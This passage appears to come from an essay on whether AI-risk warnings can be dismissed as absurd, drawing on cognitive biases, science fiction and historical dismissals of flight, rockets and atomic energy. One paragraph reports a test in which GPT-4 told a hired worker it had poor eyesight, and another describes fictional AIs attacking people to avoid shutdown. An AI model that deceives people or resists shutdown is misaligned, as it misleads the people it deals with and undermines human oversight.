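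According to Over and Evans, intelligent and educated people are just as prone as anyone else to favour arguments that suit their core values and view of the world, though more intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when researchers clearly tell them to. The question of whether machines could replace us is more likely to involve those values and views than the question of whether cigarettes are addictive.

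An argument's form can also affect how believable its conclusion seems. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* describes experiments in which people were asked to ignore the logic and say only whether a conclusion was believable. They said yes more often when the argument had a valid form, and also when it only appeared to. An argument that only looks valid can therefore make its conclusion feel less absurd without giving anyone a reason to believe it. This may be what has happened when someone stops finding a conclusion strange after an hour's conversation.

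Belief bias also occurs in AI models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports it in 12 of the 14 language models tested. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, judged 82% of syllogisms correctly when logic agreed with common belief but only 35% when they conflicted. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. A strong model is therefore a better choice for checking an argument with a strange conclusion.

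### What people can picture

An event can also seem absurd because it is hard to picture. People sometimes judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It often works. A doctor who easily remembers many patients with an illness has probably seen a lot of it. But people who hear a list of names overestimate how many were famous, because famous names are easier to remember.

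The heuristic also applies to imagined events. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win, though nobody had learned anything new about the election.

Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested whether the difficulty of imagining a disease affects how likely people think they are to catch it. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given difficult ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who had only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined the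 easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to.

This last result suggests that if someone tries to picture software killing eight billion people, finds it hard, and concludes that it won't happen, the effort itself may have lowered his estimate. People who have spent years imagining the end of the world in detail may overestimate its likelihood, since practice makes it easier to picture.

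When people have few real cases to remember, they use invented ones. The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that history contains hardly any extinction-scale disasters, and even fewer caused by new technology. He is therefore not surprised that people think of *The Terminator*, a 1984 film about a war between humans and machines, or that experts illustrate their warnings with *Jurassic Park*. Unlike a doctor's memories of patients, these examples come from fiction.

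### Why a plot is not a forecast

Writers choose plots because they are exciting. By Bayes' rule, a story is evidence that an event will happen only if writers are more likely to tell it when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. Suppose the chance that somebody would have written about a robot uprising by now is 99% if there is going to be one and 98% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, so a 10% probability of an uprising stays at about 10%. The story isn't evidence against an uprising either, because that would require writers to be less likely to tell it when an uprising is going to happen.

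In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Yudkowsky complained that people begin discussions of AI by asking how to avoid the events of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were historical cases. He argued that even a careful writer can't turn a story into a forecast, because a story has to settle every detail, including the many that a forecast has to leave open. A story that stated its uncertainty would be tedious to read, as he showed by inventing a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to be literally true, as with the invasion of Poland that forecasters found so persuasive.

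In 2002, Bostrom described a related error, which he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. Such an ending may be far more likely than a war in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. He advised giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this might raise our estimate of the total risk of extinction, because many of the ways we could die out are boring.

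Accounts of real events can have the same bias. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine, opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his version, the AI model GPT-4 could not solve a puzzle meant to keep robots off a website, so it went online and hired a human to do it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading. The researchers running the test had suggested the hiring site and handled the web browsing for the model, though GPT-4 did come up with the excuse. People repeat Harari's version because a scheming machine makes a better story. The full records of many tests, including the dull ones, are better evidence of whether AI models deceive people.

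### Good's remark and Wells's bombs

Fiction can still suggest ideas to investigate before anyone has evidence for them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. The first such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

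Good's argument was about machines that design machines, and he didn't use a novel as evidence for it. He noticed that novelists had recognized the problem of controlling such machines before most scientists had. Someone who refused to consider anything that appears in novels would have missed that problem.

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, airmen lift atomic bombs by hand and drop them over the side of an aeroplane. The bombs keep exploding for weeks, releasing half their energy in the first 17 days. Real atomic bombs release nearly all their energy in less than a millionth of a second. But Wells was right that people might one day make weapons powered by the energy inside atoms, and that a single aeroplane could then destroy a city.

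The correct part came largely from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which Wells dedicated the novel. Soddy explained that radioactive elements hold vastly more energy than any fuel. A reader in 1914 who wanted to know whether atomic bombs were possible would have done better to read Soddy, and would then have learned nothing more about the question from Wells. Even the bombs' slow burning was a guess based on radium, which gives off its energy gradually, at a rate that cannot be increased.

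*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines that President Roosevelt had known about nuclear bombs only from H. G. Wells's fiction. He could then have dismissed the idea as science fiction when Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to him about it in 1939. In fact, he set up a committee on uranium. The page advises ignoring fiction and studying the technology, because novelists are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" who are bound to be wrong. Wells's prediction of nuclear bombs shows that novelists aren't always wrong, but not that they are often right, since people remember it because it came true.

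### "Sci-fi dressed up as science"

When Hinton began to warn about AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter, professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied in *No need to wait for the future* that we should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that we were not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, if such machines are possible at all, and that imagined catastrophes distract people from real harms. Their examples include recruitment software that favours men because it has learned that most computer experts are men, and data centres that use 360,000 gallons of water a day.

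Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of the distraction. The remark about science fiction is an accusation about where the belief comes from. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 2% chance, then raises this to 10% because several experts warn of it. If he learns that they got the idea from films and have no other grounds, he should go back to 2% but no lower, because he hasn't gained a reason to think the warning false. Mittelstadt and Wachter's claim that we are not on the path to such machines would be such a reason, but they give no argument for it.

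A more careful critic might object that a danger so far found only in fiction could become real only with the help of other fictional inventions, such as swarms of microscopic robots or phrases that take control of a listener's mind. This objection is valid because every extra invention that a scenario needs makes it less likely. Faster-than-light travel and teleportation have been in stories for generations and are no closer to existing. But a critic who raises this objection has to name the missing invention, and the objection doesn't apply to dangers that need none, such as a plague or ordinary greenhouse gases.

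Science fiction also depicted the harms that people now accept as real. In the comic "Judgment Day" (1953), an astronaut refuses to admit a planet of robots to a galactic alliance because they discriminate against each other by the colour of their casings. In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), police detain a man because a computer predicts that he will commit a crime. In a Damon Knight story from the same year, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. If appearing in science fiction were enough to discredit a danger, it would discredit biased software too. This is a good answer to people who object only to the likeness, but not to a more careful critic, who can point out that biased software needed no further inventions.

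### How much is like *The Terminator*

*The Terminator* and warnings about powerful AI have two premises in common, that we may build machines more powerful than ourselves and that they may not share our goals. Yet many people who worry about AI insist that their fears are nothing like the film. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug thinks they are wrong, and that denying the likeness just to avoid sounding crazy is fundamentally dishonest, even if nobody means to deceive.

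Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, doesn't hate humanity, though people often call *The Terminator* silly because they think its machines do, whereas a real AI would harm us only because we were in its way. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back after they panic and try to switch it off. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks this would endanger the mission.

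Other parts of the comparison are unfair. Nobody expects a killer from the future. The humans in the films also stand a chance against the machines, because the plot requires it, whereas many people who warn about AI think a superintelligent AI would win easily. skluug remarks that the right description might then be "worse than Terminator".

The likeness would count against the warning if people had copied the warning from the film, but Good published his argument 19 years before *The Terminator* came out. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so in that case the film-maker borrowed from the scientist. Good had read science fiction too, and ideas have moved between science and fiction ever since. Tracing them is less useful than asking whether the two premises have any support apart from the films.

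### What films do to opinions

Drezner notes that people do not seem to process fiction fundamentally differently from fact. In a 2003 experiment by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues, people read short stories that contained some false statements about the world. They later gave some of these statements as answers in a general-knowledge quiz, and often thought they had known them before reading the stories.

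In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The researchers mentioned science fiction to some people before asking about the weapons, which strengthened this connection among the most devoted fans.

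Only the reminder was randomly assigned, so the experiment doesn't show that the films caused the opposition. People who already dislike armed machines might simply enjoy films with such machines as villains. Also, the question was whether armies should use the weapons, and a person can oppose that without thinking a robot uprising is any more likely. The study therefore gives some evidence that fiction affects what people want done about a technology, but it doesn't measure how far films distort estimates of the danger.

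Fiction can also draw attention to a danger that scientists have already established. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how the United States came to fund the search for dangerous asteroids. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* were popular in cinemas in 1998, at about the time that politicians of both parties agreed to pay for the search. Astronomers still had to use telescopes to find out how many large asteroids cross the Earth's path, because the films were no evidence of the number.

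## What the record of dismissed technologies shows

People who distrust the absurdity heuristic usually cite stories about experts who laughed at aeroplanes, rockets or atomic power. In the original documents, the experts often gave reasons that the popular versions leave out, and some of those reasons were good.

### Newcomb's flying machine

In September 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine, giving a mathematical reason to doubt that a flying machine could carry a man. If one machine is twice as long, wide and high as another of the same design, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier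 than an insect, and that a machine that could carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

The arithmetic is correct, and it helps explain why no flying bird weighs as much as a horse. But a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed, so the larger machine can carry the extra load by flying about 41% faster. An inventor also doesn't have to enlarge every part in proportion. Newcomb imagined the wing as a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, and knew of no metal that was light, stiff and strong enough. The Wrights stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wires, and their whole machine weighed about 270 kilograms.

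Newcomb raised another difficulty in The Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight. He argued that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slows down to land will fall, and he doubted that even the most imaginative inventor had solved this on paper. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reproduces the passage. Pilots can land by touching down while still moving and then stopping on the ground. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s and had landed safely from nearly all of them without an engine.

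Clarke had grounds for calling Newcomb's doubts about flight a failure of nerve, since the facts Newcomb needed were available. But Newcomb did not doubt it simply because it seemed strange. In the same 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he says the twentieth century will quite likely discover natural forces that let us fly between continents much faster than a bird. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later cited his famous sentence about known materials, machines and forces against him, but in it he denied only that these could produce a practicable machine for flying "long distances".

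People now cite Newcomb to argue that we have seen many wonders and therefore nothing is impossible. He had already objected to that argument in 1901, and thought it especially weak when applied to a wonder "long sought and never found". Flight seemed to him to be like squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving them impossible by the permitted methods. This was a reasonable use of the outside view, but nearly all the people who had tried and failed to fly had no light engine, so their failures were weak evidence about what somebody with one could do.

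### The rocket and the vacuum

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution publicised a treatise by Robert Goddard, a physics professor, on using rockets to explore the upper atmosphere. It included a calculation that an unmanned multistage rocket could reach the Moon. On 13 January an editorial writer at the New York Times objected that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react", and added that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught daily in high schools.

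The editorial writer had misunderstood Newton. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. If a 1,000-kilogram rocket throws 10 kilograms of gas backwards at 2,000 metres a second, the remaining 990 kilograms gain about 20 metres a second forwards, and air would only slow it down. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, Goddard showed by experiment in 1916 that a rocket works in a vacuum, and he described the experiments in the treatise that the editorial writer mocked.

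The editorial was less hostile than its reputation. In the transcription in *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums*, it begins by describing the rocket as a practicable and promising way to send instruments to the top of the atmosphere. The ending, reproduced on the fan blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008), allows that the rocket "may reach the moon" if it is going fast enough when it leaves the air. The writer also thought Jules Verne had made the same mistake as Goddard, though a pardonable one in a novel, but both men were right.

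On 17 July 1969, with Apollo 11 on its way to the Moon, the newspaper printed a correction saying that further investigation had confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton. Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written* gives the text.

### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's Times, quoted at length in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The press cable printed in New Zealand as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) included the remark but left out his reason for it.

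Rutherford was describing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so on average the experimenters put in more energy than they got out. He was right about that, and no power station today runs by firing protons at atoms. In another version of the remark, he limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available. Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), also includes the moonshine remark, but a few sentences earlier it predicts that the neutron, discovered the year before, would be a very powerful research tool. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it.

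The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and was irritated by it. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* preserves his recollection that he was crossing a street in London when he realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split two more. By the eightieth round, about 10^24 atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, would be splitting at once. The reaction would produce the extra neutrons itself, so Rutherford's complaint about wasted protons would no longer matter. Popular accounts date the idea to 12 September, the day of the Times report, though BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October.

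Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls much of Szilard's 1934 patent application a confused mess. It relied on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had observed, and one of its proposed reactions, with beryllium, uses up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent. One reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had suggested double neutrons in 1920, so they were hardly a crank's invention. After chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, Szilard understood the consequences sooner than most because he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years.

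Rutherford may not even have meant what he said. Backreaction reports an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, feared it would lead to a terrible weapon, and deliberately played the idea down. Jenkin may be wrong, but an expert's public dismissal is poor evidence of what he privately believes if he has a reason to discourage people.

### The trial of Lee de Forest

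In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, one of Yudkowsky's examples is the 1913 fraud case against Lee de Forest. The prosecutor supposedly thought de Forest's promise to send the human voice across the Atlantic was absurd.

The quotation about "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" appears in *Father of Radio* (de Forest, 1950), an autobiography published 37 years after the trial. Newspapers at the time described a more ordinary fraud. According to the Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912), the indictment accused de Forest and his partners of telling investors that their companies paid dividends out of commercial profits. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) summarises the prosecution's opening speech and does not mention the Atlantic. The prosecutor said that the Navy had found the company's radio telephones useless aboard its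 ships, but that the sellers kept announcing that business was flourishing and paid 12% dividends with the money from new shares.

The prosecutor may still have made the remark later in the six-week trial. The jury convicted three of the defendants and acquitted de Forest and his patent lawyer, so it did distinguish between an inventor who believed his own forecasts and salesmen who kept the proceeds.

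By de Forest's account, the prosecutor made a worse mistake when he held up an audion, the glass bulb at the centre of the company's patents, and called it worthless and "not even a good lamp". He had only looked at the bulb, which could amplify a faint electrical signal. A few months earlier, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, whose engineers had tested the audion, had paid $50,000 for the right to use it on its telephone lines, through a lawyer who hid the buyer's identity. De Forest later heard that its directors had been willing to pay $500,000.

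Retellings have also embellished the ending. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008) says that de Forest sent his own voice from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower, but de Forest himself credits the transmission to engineers at Western Electric, the telephone company's manufacturing arm.

### Utter bilge

When Richard Woolley landed in London in January 1956 to take up his post as Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about interplanetary travel. "It's utter bilge," he replied, according to Time's *Science*. He didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money, and he asked what good it would do. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* gives a longer version, in which Woolley adds that we would learn much more about the universe by spending the same amount on astronomical equipment.

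Woolley's reasons concern cost and value, not physical law. Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, agreed with Woolley for a different reason. He thought grown men were indulging science-fiction fantasies about going to Mars with goldfish bowls over their heads, and suggested they take up model yachting.

The astronomer Mike Dworetsky defended Woolley in a letter to Times Higher Education. Woolley had said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war, and he knew that satellites were on the way. His estimate was good, since the Apollo programme cost about $26 billion and the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Korean War. He did not foresee that a government would pay that much for prestige.

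Dworetsky was correcting a popular misquotation. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* attributes "Space travel is bunk" to Woolley's predecessor, two weeks before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, but the words, the year and the astronomer are all wrong. Other popular quotations have even less evidence to support them. Nobody has found a record of Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, saying in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented, or of Thomas Watson of IBM saying that there was a world market for about five computers. People keep repeating such lines because they are short, foolish and more fun to quote than remarks that include their reasons.

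### Dismissals that were right

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or solutions to the three geometry problems that Newcomb would mention in 1901. The academy had no proof that any of these was impossible, but it had seen a long run of failures and wanted to stop spending time on new attempts. Mathematicians proved the geometry problems insoluble in the nineteenth century, and physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. No one has built a working perpetual-motion machine in the 250 years since the announcement.

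Other correct dismissals came from people who tried to repeat an experiment. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he said made a faint spark look slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists said they had seen the effect. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to be bending the rays, but Blondlot kept reading out the same measurements.

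In the 1960s Soviet chemists described polywater, a syrupy form of water that boiled and froze at unusual temperatures. It turned out to be ordinary water contaminated with impurities, and an American chemist found that his sweat gave a very similar spectrum. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the heat they reported or find the neutrons that such fusion should have released.

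The EmDrive, invented around 2001, is a closed metal cone filled with microwaves that supposedly propels itself without expelling anything. This would violate the conservation of momentum, the same law that makes Goddard's rocket work. A NASA laboratory reported a tiny thrust in 2016. In 2021 a team in Dresden reported that the apparent thrust came from parts of the apparatus warming and shifting, and that it vanished when they changed the mounting.

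Some technologies that well-informed people predicted have not arrived. In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, one molecule at a time. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins without such fingers. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, which is some evidence for Smalley's side but doesn't show that one is impossible.

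### What the stories leave out

Anyone who wants to know whether dismissals are reliable needs examples of four kinds.

| | Arrived | Has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent people dismissed it | Aeroplanes, Moon rockets, atomic power | Perpetual motion, cold fusion, the EmDrive |
| Prominent people expected it | Colour television, weather satellites | Molecular assemblers, atomic-powered cars |

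Books about foolish experts include only technologies that experts dismissed and that later worked. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called such cases "a highly self-selected sample", and another quoted Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown.

Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 ideas, and 20 of them eventually succeeded. The experts were right 98% of the time. But popular histories leave out the other 980, and a reader who knows only the 20 will think that whatever experts call absurd comes true. A reader who also remembers a few failures can still be misled. Someone who remembers 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures will recall 18 successes and about 10 failures, so the success rate will seem to be 64% instead of 2%.

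To judge whether the experts had any skill, we need to know both the true rate and what happened to the ideas they took seriously. The next table describes two imaginary worlds, each with 1,000 dismissed ideas and 1,000 expected ones.

| | Dismissed ideas that arrived | Expected ideas that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can tell good ideas from bad | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Experts cannot tell | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |

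If experts can tell which ideas will succeed, their dismissal of an idea is strong evidence against it. In that case, they dismissed 66% of the ideas that failed and only 4% of those that succeeded, so a dismissal reduces the odds that an idea will succeed about 17-fold. If experts can't tell, a dismissal is no evidence at all. Both cases include the same 20 embarrassing stories of experts dismissing an idea that later succeeded, so no number of such stories could show which case is true.

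Science fiction enthusiasts select their examples in the same way. *Many important technologies start out as science fiction before becoming real*, a forum post for people who want to explain the dangers of AI, lists seven successes, including video calls, space travel and the atomic bombs in Wells's novel. It recommends memorising the Wells example. The list omits Wells's time machine and invisible man, which have not become real.

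A list of correct dismissals is just as selective, and it can include technologies that have only not arrived yet. A count made too early therefore overstates how often sceptics are right. Newcomb's doubts about flying machines seemed correct until the Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy still seemed correct when he died in 1937, before anyone knew that uranium could split.

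### Grading the futurists

A fairer test uses predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against picking those who are famous because they got something big right. In response, Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous mainly for their novels. Arb collected more than 400 predictions from their non-fiction, most of them Clarke's, and judged whether each had come true by its date. Leaving out the unclear cases, it marked 44% of Asimov's predictions correct, 47% of Clarke's and 37% of Heinlein's.

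In his 2022 essay on the results, "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine", Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between. Clarke's percentage was the highest, but Karnofsky also considered how hard the predictions were and how confidently the writers made them.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict a few months later. Luu took well-known futurists, many of them from a list on Wikipedia, and graded those who had made enough checkable predictions. Most did very badly. Luu also thought that Arb had graded its three writers too generously. Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, while Kurzweil had given himself 86% on his predictions for 2009. Even allowing for different selections of predictions, a gap that wide means that a hit rate depends a good deal on who does the grading.

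Luu found that the worst forecasters tended to extend trends indefinitely and to know a little about many subjects, while the better ones knew a field well and learned from their mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan had the best result in the review, scoring 100% mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions, a method very like the absurdity heuristic. But Caplan chose which bets to take, so his score, like a sceptic's good record on Bigfoot, is weak evidence of how well the method works on harder questions.

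Fye and colleagues (2013) compared published technology forecasts with what happened and tested nine features that might affect accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a clear difference. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as fitting a curve to past data, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late, which counts against Clarke's view that reasonable-sounding predictions nearly always turn out too conservative.

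Kott and Perconti (2018) studied forecasts that military writers made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, and judged them quite accurate overall by several measures. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. So specialists, at least, can forecast developments in their own field 20 to 30 years ahead with some success.

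None of these researchers measured how often ideas that people called absurd came true. They graded predictions by futurists and experts, and nobody recorded which ones had seemed absurd at the time. Arb's figures of 37% to 47% are far above 15%, the rate above which "I don't know" scores better than a confident 1% under the logarithmic score. But many of those predictions probably sounded sensible when they were made, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky was right about absurd ones. The same limitation applies to a list of predictions from 1900 that one of his commenters remembered reading, about half of which had come true.

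A study that measured it would need predictions from a particular year and ratings of how absurd they seemed to people at the time. Ratings made today would not work, because hardly anyone can now hear "a machine that flies" as people heard it in 1900. Historians could use old reviews, letters and editorials instead, though people are more likely to write down their scorn for an idea that others are taking seriously. Researchers could also collect ratings of current predictions and check in thirty years which ones came true.

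### Laws and loopholes

Even without such a study, we can ask which kinds of reasons for dismissal have held up. Failed replication has worked well, but it applies only to reports of something already happening. Blondlot said his rays were in the room, so Wood could remove the prism and see whether the results changed. Newcomb and Woolley dismissed things nobody had yet done, so they had no experiment to repeat. The nearest equivalent is a long series of failed attempts, and how strongly it counts against the next one depends on whether that attempt uses anything new, such as an engine.

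Physical laws have been good grounds for dismissing a technology when they rule out every possible design. Conservation of energy forbids a perpetual-motion machine however its wheels and magnets are arranged. Newcomb's law of squares and cubes limits only a machine whose parts all grow in the same proportion, and the Wrights didn't build one like that. Bickerton's calculation about nitroglycerine ruled out only a projectile that carried all its fuel to the Moon, and Rutherford's remark held for protons but not for a chain reaction. So a critic who cites a law should also ask whether a different design would avoid the limit.

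The critic also has to apply the law correctly. The New York Times writer confidently cited Newton's law but got it backwards. Reading Goddard's treatise or asking a physicist would have prevented the mistake.

Arguments that a technology will cost too much are weaker than arguments that it is physically impossible, because they depend on what people will want. Woolley knew roughly what a trip to the Moon would cost, but he was guessing when he said that nobody would pay for it. Astronomers have no special knowledge of what people will pay for, so his title gave the guess more authority than it deserved.

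Pharos offered nothing that anyone could check. Unfamiliarity is some evidence against an invention, since most odd-sounding inventions fail. It can justify a low prior probability, but that probability has to change when somebody produces a calculation or a test. Goddard had produced both by 1920, and Pharos was still mocking the goldfish bowls 36 years later.

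## How earlier warnings that sounded fantastic were judged

Warnings are harder to judge than inventions. People can test an aeroplane by flying it, but a predicted disaster that doesn't happen may have been impossible, unlikely, or prevented. So when reviewing warnings that once sounded fantastic, it helps to ask what changed people's minds as well as how things turned out.

### Setting fire to the air

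In 1942 Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take this chance.

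Teller's colleagues could check the idea, and they soon found reasons to think it wouldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei with enough energy react whenever they touch.

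Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which they called disquieting.

No bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the margin was 1.6, so the risk was lower than that small margin suggests. The physicists estimated that the reaction would need a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from fusion would escape from a smaller one before sharing their energy. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the first bomb split about a kilogram.

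They still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

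In the talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski contrasts this case with superintelligence. He says the Los Alamos physicists could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has such laws for machine intelligence, but that is a problem for anyone who is sure it is safe or sure it isn't.

### Rocks from space

Astronomers who warned about asteroids complained that people laughed when they brought the subject up, a reaction they called the "giggle factor". In the first half of the twentieth century, many geologists thought even the Moon's craters were volcanic. In 1960, Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues reported that a large crater in Arizona contained coesite, a form of quartz that needs far higher pressure than a volcanic eruption can produce.

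In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from when the dinosaurs died out held far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had caused the extinction. Critics reasonably asked where the crater was. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified it as a structure about 180 kilometres wide, buried under younger rock at Chicxulub in Mexico. Geophysicists looking for oil had noticed the structure more than a decade earlier.

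By January 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an object about 2 kilometres wide would hit the Earth in the next century and kill a large share of humanity. That July, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. One fragment left a dark mark about as wide as the Earth.

The comet's collision with Jupiter was weaker evidence about the danger to Earth than the Mexican crater was, since Jupiter is a much bigger target and its gravity pulls in many more comets. But the photographs made an impact easy to picture, so the availability heuristic happened to push opinion in the right direction.

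In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and by about 2011 it had. None of those it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. The search showed that most of the risk people had started to worry about was absent, at least for now, which nobody could have learned by dismissing the warning. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission needed to change Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by at least 73 seconds to succeed, and it shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes.

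### Grey goo

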